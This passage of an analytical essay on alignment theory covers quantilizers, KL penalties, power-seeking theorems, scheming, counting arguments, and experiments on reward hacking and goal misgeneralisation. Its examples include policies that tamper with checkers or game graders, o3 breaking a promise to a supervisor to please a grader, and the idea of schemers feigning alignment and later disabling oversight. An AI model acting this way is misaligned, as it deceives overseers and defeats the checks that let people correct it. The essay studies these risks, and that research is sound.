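The tie depends on all three being reliable. Suppose each error on a list has a 90% chance of being genuine, and false alarms are not penalised. A list of five then contains five genuine errors only 59% of the time, while a list of eight contains at least five 99.5% of the time. Training would push the policy towards longer lists until failures became rare. A policy that lists eight errors may therefore have learned to leave a safety margin rather than to find as many errors as possible.

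### Quantilizers and the KL penalty

Some proposed designs specify what an agent should do once several options are good enough. Jessica Taylor at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) designed one of them, the quantilizer, as an alternative to maximisers. MIRI announced it in *New paper* (2015), which gives the example of a maximiser whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not that causes a crash.

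A quantilizer starts from a base distribution that its designers trust, such as the actions a careful person might take. It ranks the actions by utility, keeps the best fraction q of the probability, and samples from that fraction in the original proportions. Its probability of taking any action a is therefore at most

base(a) / q

With q at 10%, a quantilizer is at most ten times as likely to take any given action as the base distribution is. If actions drawn from the base distribution cause a disaster once in a million decisions, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 100,000. A maximiser would cause a disaster every time if a disastrous action had the highest score.

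With a KL penalty and a reward of 1 or 0, the optimal policy approaches a quantilizer as β approaches zero. The quantilizer's base is the reference policy, and its q is s, the reference policy's success rate. In this limit, the policy drops all wrong answers and gives each correct answer 1/s times its reference probability. At any positive β, wrong answers keep some probability.

However, a quantilizer's designer chooses q, while s depends on how hard the prompt is. Suppose one in 10,000 of the reference policy's responses passes by tampering with the checker. The table compares the filtered policy with a quantilizer whose q is fixed at 10%.

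| Reference success rate | Filtered policy succeeds | Filtered policy tampers | Quantilizer succeeds | Quantilizer tampers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0.02% | 100% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 100% | 1% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 0.02% | 100% | 50% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The success rates include tampering, as the checker would count it as success. The filtered policy always reaches the ceiling, but on very hard prompts it does so largely by tampering. The quantilizer limits tampering on those prompts, but its success rate is low. A KL-penalised policy is therefore most like a quantilizer, and safest, on prompts that the reference policy could already solve fairly often.

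The resemblance also weakens if the reward has more than two values. With β at 0.04, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's probability relative to another's by exp(25), or about 70 billion, whereas a quantilizer never multiplies an action's probability by more than 1/q.

Training with a KL penalty also differs from quantilization in its base distribution and in how its limit works. The reference policy is usually the model at the start of training, and perhaps nobody has checked whether its rarer responses are safe. A quantilizer applies its rule to every decision, whereas a KL penalty acts only during training, on the training prompts.

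### Aiming at a target

An aspiration-based agent aims for an expected result equal to a target. If the target is four paperclips, ten is good enough for a satisficer but too many for an aspiration-based agent. If one action makes two paperclips and another makes ten, the aspiration-based agent can average four by choosing the first 75% of the time and the second 25% of the time.

This prevents the agent from maximising the number of paperclips, unless the target is the highest number possible. But it still leaves many plans to choose from. A plan with a 0.4% chance of making 1,000 paperclips and a 99.6% chance of making none also averages four. The designers have to add rules, such as a preference for predictable results or small side effects. The agent also needs accurate estimates of how much each action produces, whereas a maximiser only needs to know which action produces the most.

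A reward can have a similar effect if it penalises too much as well as too little. Lambert's thermostat gets no reward at 73 degrees, so training corrects it for overheating the room. Training doesn't correct the error-finding model for listing more than five errors, because it loses no reward by listing 12.

### Can good-enough choices still favour power?

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, argue that agents don't need to be maximisers to tend to seek power. By power they mean, roughly, the ability to reach many different outcomes. In their simplest example, from the video game Pac-Man, the player can die immediately, or survive and end up with either a cherry or an apple.

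There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. A maximiser survives in the four where death is not worth 10. In the other two, swapping death's utility with either the cherry's or the apple's makes a maximiser survive.

The general theorem applies to any decision procedure with an adjustable parameter, such as a utility function. The procedure is retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a set B if rearranging the parameter can always turn a choice of A into a choice of B. If there are n such rearrangements, and they all lead to different parameters, then at least n times as many arrangements of the parameter favour B as favour A. In the Pac-Man example, A is death, B is survival and n is 2.

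Turner and Tadepalli prove that any procedure that depends only on the expected utilities of its options is retargetable in this sense, provided the larger set of outcomes contains suitable copies of the smaller one. One such procedure is a satisficer that picks at random among the outcomes above its threshold. With a threshold of 7, it accepts only the outcome worth 10, so it survives in four of the six orders. With a threshold of 4, it accepts two outcomes. In four of the orders, one of those outcomes is death, and the satisficer dies half the time. In the other two orders, it always survives.

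Averaged over all six orders of the three outcomes, the satisficer survives two thirds of the time with either threshold, because its rule treats the outcomes alike. If there were one way to die and 99 ways to survive, the average would be 99%, again with either threshold.

These averages treat every arrangement of the utilities as equally likely. Developers don't assign rewards to outcomes at random, so the theorem doesn't give the probability that a real system will seek power. Turner and Tadepalli write that their results don't prove that anyone will build such a system. They also don't see how to apply the theorem to some complex environments, including partially observable ones with infinitely many states, and they note that a trained policy doesn't necessarily have the reward as its goal.

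The theorem also fails for a procedure that doesn't respond to its parameter. One example from Turner and Tadepalli is a "stubborn" rule that always chooses the same action. Another is DQN, an older learning algorithm, in the game Montezuma's Revenge. DQN explores too poorly to leave the first room, so rewarding items elsewhere can't train it to leave. A better algorithm might stay when a key in the first room is worth more than a sword outside, and leave when the sword is worth more. Turner and Tadepalli therefore expect more capable training methods to be more retargetable.

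In that example, they assume that every item has a different value. They note that if all the items had the same value, the algorithm's own bias would keep the agent in the first room. A policy choosing among responses that all earn the ceiling reward is in much the same position. Swapping the rewards of those responses changes nothing, so the reward can't redirect the policy's choice.

Whether that choice favours power depends on what breaks the tie. If the policy picked among its options at random, it would usually end up in the larger set of outcomes. If it kept doing what the model did before reinforcement learning, it would be closer to the stubborn rule, and the theorem would not apply. The earlier evidence on tied answers suggests that common responses often stay common or become more so, and therefore that the model's earlier behaviour matters more than the number of available outcomes.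 The reward still determines which responses reach the ceiling, and training may be retargetable in that respect.

Even where the theorem applies, the power involved may be as slight as avoiding a ghost in Pac-Man. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims: that power would help an agent reach its goals, that the agent will pursue power, and that it will do so to a degree catastrophic for humanity. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he has other values too. He argues that an earlier theorem by Turner and colleagues doesn't establish the third claim, and he expects many of his criticisms to apply to the theorems that extend it.

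### Tests that could separate the cases

The error-finding example suggests three tests, each on a document with 12 errors. A tester could raise the cap, so that every error after the fifth earns extra credit, or move the threshold, so that full marks require eight errors. The tester could also control how much extra effort the model needs to report more than five errors. If it needs none, the model chooses between two finished lists, one with five errors and one with 12, while the higher cap is in force. This is Tenenbaum's case of two written offers.

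The table shows how many errors each policy would submit, assuming that every policy is reliable and that the prompt determines what counts as enough for the satisficer.

| Policy | Cap raised | Threshold moved to eight | Free choice of five or 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds as many errors as possible | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Earns as much credit as possible | 12 | 8 or more | 12 |
| Balances credit against effort | Depends on the effort | 8, if worth the effort | 12 |
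| Satisficer | 5 | 8 | Either |
| Fixed habit of five | 5 | 5 | Probably 5 |

Raising the cap distinguishes a satisficer from a policy that seeks credit, and moving the threshold distinguishes it from a fixed habit. The third policy in the table, which corresponds to Tucker's Mary, can look like a satisficer until submitting extra errors has no downside. The tester could therefore reduce that downside step by step. Mary's policy should then submit more errors, approaching 12, while a satisficer should have no reason to submit more.

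The tester has to keep the model's weights fixed. If training continued under the new rule, even a policy with a fixed habit could learn to list more errors, and the test would measure what the model can learn instead of how it already behaves. The training prompts should also have stated the scoring rule. Otherwise, a model might ignore a new rule only because it had never used one.

Other explanations need checking. A model that stops at five may be unable to find more, so the tester should also ask it directly for every error. A model that finds 12 after the cap rises may be treating the new cap as an instruction rather than seeking credit. Telling it that there are more errors but that finding them earns no credit would help to distinguish the two. Running the same tests on the model before reinforcement learning would show whether the behaviour was already there.

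No one appears to have published results from running these tests on a language model trained to its reward ceiling. In the one-problem experiments, Wang and colleagues changed which answer to the sail problem earned the reward, but they trained a new model each time.

The nearest result comes from a much simpler agent. As Thorstad recounts, Langosco di Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to open chests with keys. In new environments with plenty of keys, it ignored the chests and kept collecting keys. This resembles the surplus test because the agent already had more keys than it could use. But the study examined how learned goals carry over to new settings, and it did not vary a cap, a threshold or a price.

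Thorstad considers this mistake unlikely in a language model, since any current one can explain why hoarding keys would be pointless. But a model's explanation is weaker evidence than its choices. A model that correctly describes the sensible point to stop might still stop too early or too late.

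## When reward cannot tell motives apart, what decides between them?

A KL penalty or an entropy bonus can favour one answer over another with equal reward, because the answers are different texts with different probabilities. Neither can distinguish between two motives that give every training response the same probability. The remaining influences on which motive the model learns are its starting point, the inductive bias of training, any small difference in reward, and drift in the weights.

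### Selection by behaviour

In December 2025, the AI safety researchers Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioral selection model for predicting an AI's motives. It treats a trained model as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence what the model does. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. If several patterns do equally well, their relative influence depends on implicit priors, meaning how readily the network and its earlier training produce each one.

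At least three kinds of motivation could earn high reward in training. A fitness-seeker wants reward, or something close to it, for its own sake. A schemer has some other long-term goal and earns reward in training so that it will still have influence later. A kludge is a bundle of narrower aims that happen to work in training, such as passing the visible tests and pleasing the user. All three could write the same code during training, but after deployment a schemer might disable oversight. A kludge probably wouldn't, because such a plan would be so different from anything it did in training.

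A small calculation shows how selection and priors combine. Suppose 8% of a model's behaviour initially comes from a motive to solve the task, 2% from a motive to satisfy the checker, and 90% from habits that earn half the maximum reward. Each round of training multiplies each share by exp(reward), then rescales the shares to total 100%.

| | Solve the task | Satisfy the checker | Other habits |
|---|---|---|---|
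| Start | 8% | 2% | 90% |
| Exact tie, 20 rounds | 80% | 20% | under 0.1% |
| Exact tie, 1,000 rounds | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Solving earns 0.99, 20 rounds | 77% | 23% | under 0.1% |
| Solving earns 0.99, 1,000 rounds | 0.02% | 99.98% | 0% |

If the two motives earn exactly the same reward, selection removes the other habits and keeps these two at their original 4-to-1 ratio. But if the checker wrongly rejects one correct solution in 100, and the second motive leads the policy to anticipate and avoid those rejections, the second motive eventually displaces the first. In a real network, motives aren't stored separately and several can contribute to one response, so the numbers only illustrate the logic.

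One of the two authors later cautioned that the model leaves out an AI's own reflection and deliberation, which might be the main cause of its motives. The same author compared AIs to people, whose motives come from culture as well as natural selection. AI motives could likewise keep changing after deployment, especially if copies of an AI can communicate and remember what they learn.

### Do goals stop changing once a model seeks reward?

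In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) examines the idea that a model's goals stop changing once it deliberately seeks reward in training. He calls this the crystallization hypothesis.

In this argument, a model consists of a "goal slot" and the machinery that achieves the goal in the slot. Suppose a model wants to make paperclips after training and expects training to change this goal if it earns a low reward. It therefore pursues reward as well as it can. Putting a different goal in the slot would not improve its behaviour in training, so training improves only the machinery.

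Carlsmith doubts that goals and abilities are so separate. He imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks for a million years in return for billions of dollars to give away. Throughout, a machine adjusts the altruist's brain to reinforce any stacking that goes better than expected. This would probably change his values as well as his technique, and he might come to love good brickwork for its own sake.

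He also doubts that the two motives earn equal reward. A schemer spends effort thinking about training and watching for a chance to defect. A model that simply wanted reward wouldn't need to do this and might earn slightly more, in which case training would tend to change the schemer's goal.

A looser version of the hypothesis allows the model's goals to change, as long as the model would still want the changed goals to succeed. Carlsmith's example is an animal rights activist who works at a factory farm to earn money for the cause. The activist might become less sensitive to the animals there but still donate the money in the end.

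### What would make a goal drift?

Katja Grace, another AI researcher, pointed out to Carlsmith that many different goals would give a model the same reason to seek reward. If wanting paperclips and wanting staples both lead to perfect behaviour in training, the reward does nothing to keep the model wanting paperclips. The goal could then "float around", as Carlsmith puts it, or regularisation might change it. A model that expected this would have less reason to seek reward to protect its goal, which undermines the original argument.

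Even when nothing holds a goal in place, it drifts only if training updates the model, and a GRPO group whose answers are all correct provides no update. If every group were all correct and the objective contained only the reward, the goal would stay fixed once the optimizer's momentum had died away, whether or not the model was trying to protect it.

Among the sources of drift described earlier, weight decay is probably too weak to replace one goal with another, and momentum is too brief. Sampling noise can last longer, but it makes particular responses more or less likely, so it can change a goal only if the weights that affect those responses also affect the goal.

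Updates from unsolved prompts are a stronger candidate, because they remain large after other prompts saturate. They also push in consistent directions rather than at random. For example, a long series of hard coding problems might make a model more persistent or more attentive to tests.

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes describes a similar pull in a hypothetical brain-like AI with a separate learning algorithm for its desires. Continued updates bring those desires closer to the reward function, including its errors. If the updates stop early, the desires depend more on the order of the AI's past experiences. The AI might also limit the updates itself by avoiding certain situations, much as a person might refuse a first cigarette for fear of addiction.

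### Are the resulting goals effectively random?

Some writers argue that a capable model will seek reward in training whatever its long-term goal, so the gradient on that goal is zero and the goal ends up effectively random. But a zero gradient leaves a goal unchanged, so the conclusion follows only if the goal was already arbitrary or something scrambled it. One suggestion is that training keeps replacing a model's less efficient machinery, so the final goals may be stored in weights that earlier goals never shaped.

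The counting argument gives a different reason. In the general form that *counting arguments in ai safety* sets out, a space contains many more Xs than Ys, so one should expect an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?* applies this to models that fully optimise their training objective. (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the standard method of adjusting a network's weights.)

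A model might optimise the training objective because that objective is its final goal, or because its goal is to follow whatever objective its trainers intend. Each of these requires a very specific goal. The model might also pursue the objective as a means to something else, and a great many long-term goals would give it a reason to do so. A model picked at random from those that optimise the objective would therefore probably be deceptive.

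The argument is strongest when it doesn't assume that all goals are equally likely. Suppose the intended goal is 1,000 times as likely as any particular hidden goal. If a million hidden goals would produce the same behaviour in training, the model is still 1,000 times as likely to have one of them as to have the intended goal.

The essay also argues that gradient descent doesn't correct this imbalance. When a model's goal already agrees with the training objective in 99% of cases, fixing the remaining 1% brings little extra reward. Meanwhile, as the model learns about the world, it also learns about the training process, which makes deception easier. The essay grants that the argument could fail if models care only about the current episode, since they would gain nothing later from deceiving their trainers now.

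In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Belrose and Pope reply that a similar count would predict severe overfitting. Far more networks fit the training data and fail on new data than do well on both, yet trained networks usually generalise. Training doesn't pick networks at random, so the number of solutions of each kind is a poor guide to which kind training will find.

Critics answer that researchers had to develop methods that avoid overfitting, and nobody has shown that current methods avoid scheming. This is a fair reason not to take comfort from the comparison with overfitting. But it also implies that the outcome depends on the training method, and we can learn little about that by counting goals.

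A bias towards simple goals can exactly cancel the greater number of complex ones. Suppose there are 2ⁿ goals that take n extra bits to specify. A prior that halves with each extra bit gives each of them 2⁻ⁿ of the weight of a goal that needs no extra bits. A million goals that each take 20 extra bits then have about the same total weight as one simple goal. Nobody knows the real prior over motives in a language model, but in the earlier experiments on tied answers, the model's starting point clearly favoured some answers over others.

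### Does reward become the model's goal?

Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward shapes an agent's thinking but does not define what the agent wants. Suppose a robot earns reward for putting trash in a bin. The computations it is using at that moment probably recognise trash and move its arm, and the update strengthens those. If the robot has no thoughts about reward, the update cannot strengthen them.

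Turner argues that when training selects agents that get a lot of reward, it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot's target is the only red object in the room, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disagreed in a comment on the essay. He expects a model that understands the world well to get more reward by choosing actions it thinks will be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. The two would do equally well only if the reward matched task completion perfectly in practice, which he calls an extremely strong condition. Byrnes replied that an agent might come to value the task early, before it encounters any mismatch between reward and task completion, and later avoid situations that would change what it values.

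In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They used saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and a second copy on documents that reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

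| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the grader's supposed preference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In 14 other coding evaluations, where the conflict was over harmless matters of style, the model also became more likely on average to side with the grader during the run.

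These results fit Christiano's prediction better than Turner's, but they don't show what happens when two motives earn exactly the same reward. Real graders make mistakes, so a model that anticipated those mistakes may have earned slightly more. Turner also described how thoughts about reward could grow stronger once an agent has them, and he wrote that he had not yet analysed agents that start as pretrained language models. Pretraining exposes such a model to text about graders before reinforcement learning begins. The invented documents may also have had unintended effects, since both sets made the early version break fewer promises than before.

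### Experiments in simple games

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), the source of the earlier keys-and-chests experiment, demonstrated this in a video game called CoinRun. The agent earns a reward for reaching a coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually avoided the obstacles and ran past the coin to the end.

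Such an agent can still look successful. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, so most of the first agent's successes were probably accidental.

Langosco and colleagues found that the agent's behaviour improved greatly when they separated the two aims by placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

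If no training example distinguishes between two aims, which one the policy learns depends on inductive bias. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found the opposite bias, with shape generally influencing agents' choices more than colour did. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes and tested them on 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes from outside the training set. The difference between the two studies suggests that a bias measured in one setting may not hold in another.

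The choices were still largely consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, and in 89.73% of the pairs held back for testing, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Although training had left these preferences open, they were partly predictable from the agent's history. When an agent trained on one goal and then another, it often still valued features of the first. If the two goals shared a colour or shape, reversing their order could change the agent's final preferences considerably.

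### Experiments in language models

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) used GRPO to train language models on multiple-choice maths problems in which the correct answer was always option A. A model could earn the reward by solving the problem or by always choosing A. They then tested the models on problems with the options shuffled.

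Many models had learned to choose A. Qwen2.5-1.5B did so on 99% of test questions and scored 26%, compared with 67% for the same model trained with shuffled options. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly continued to solve the problems, but size alone didn't prevent models from learning to choose A, since Llama 3.1-8B did so 94% of the time.

The two strategies didn't earn exactly the same reward for every model. If Qwen2.5-1.5B could solve about two thirds of the problems, choosing A would earn it noticeably more reward than solving them. In the first stage of training, models also had to answer with a letter and no written reasoning, which made solving harder. The rewards were probably closer to equal for the larger Qwen2.5 models.

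The models that chose A could sometimes still solve the problems. According to a language model that judged the answers, Qwen2.5-3B reached the correct solution in its reasoning but then chose a wrong option on 66% of questions. A stricter check of the numbers in its reasoning put this at 19%. The habit of choosing A also spread to other subjects. After 200 more training steps with shuffled options, two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of MMLU questions.

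Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, varied their models' starting point. The models assigned trading crews to jobs in an invented world. A crew could be the right choice because it was the cheapest or because a charter, which never mentions cost, gave it priority. Before learning the task, some models were trained on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit.

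Both models then learned by imitation from 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the researchers later made these motives conflict, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second maximised profit 92% of the time. Because the examples fit both motives, the models' earlier reading determined which motive each followed.

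That influence was easy to override. When 164 of the examples, or 2%, favoured the opposite motive, charter-following in the first model fell from 90% to 13%, and profit-seeking in the second fell from 92% to 46%. The first model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so asking it about its motives would not have revealed the change. Most of these results come from a single training run per setting.

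In a different model, the earlier reading about the charter increased charter-following by 34% after imitation training, but by only 8% after GRPO without written reasoning. Both the charter model and the control model then usually chose the cheaper crew. Baines and colleagues don't establish why. Finding the cheapest crew is probably easier than applying several rules in the right order, so pursuing profit may have earned the models more reward while they were still learning. When the charter model could reason in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the cheaper crew.
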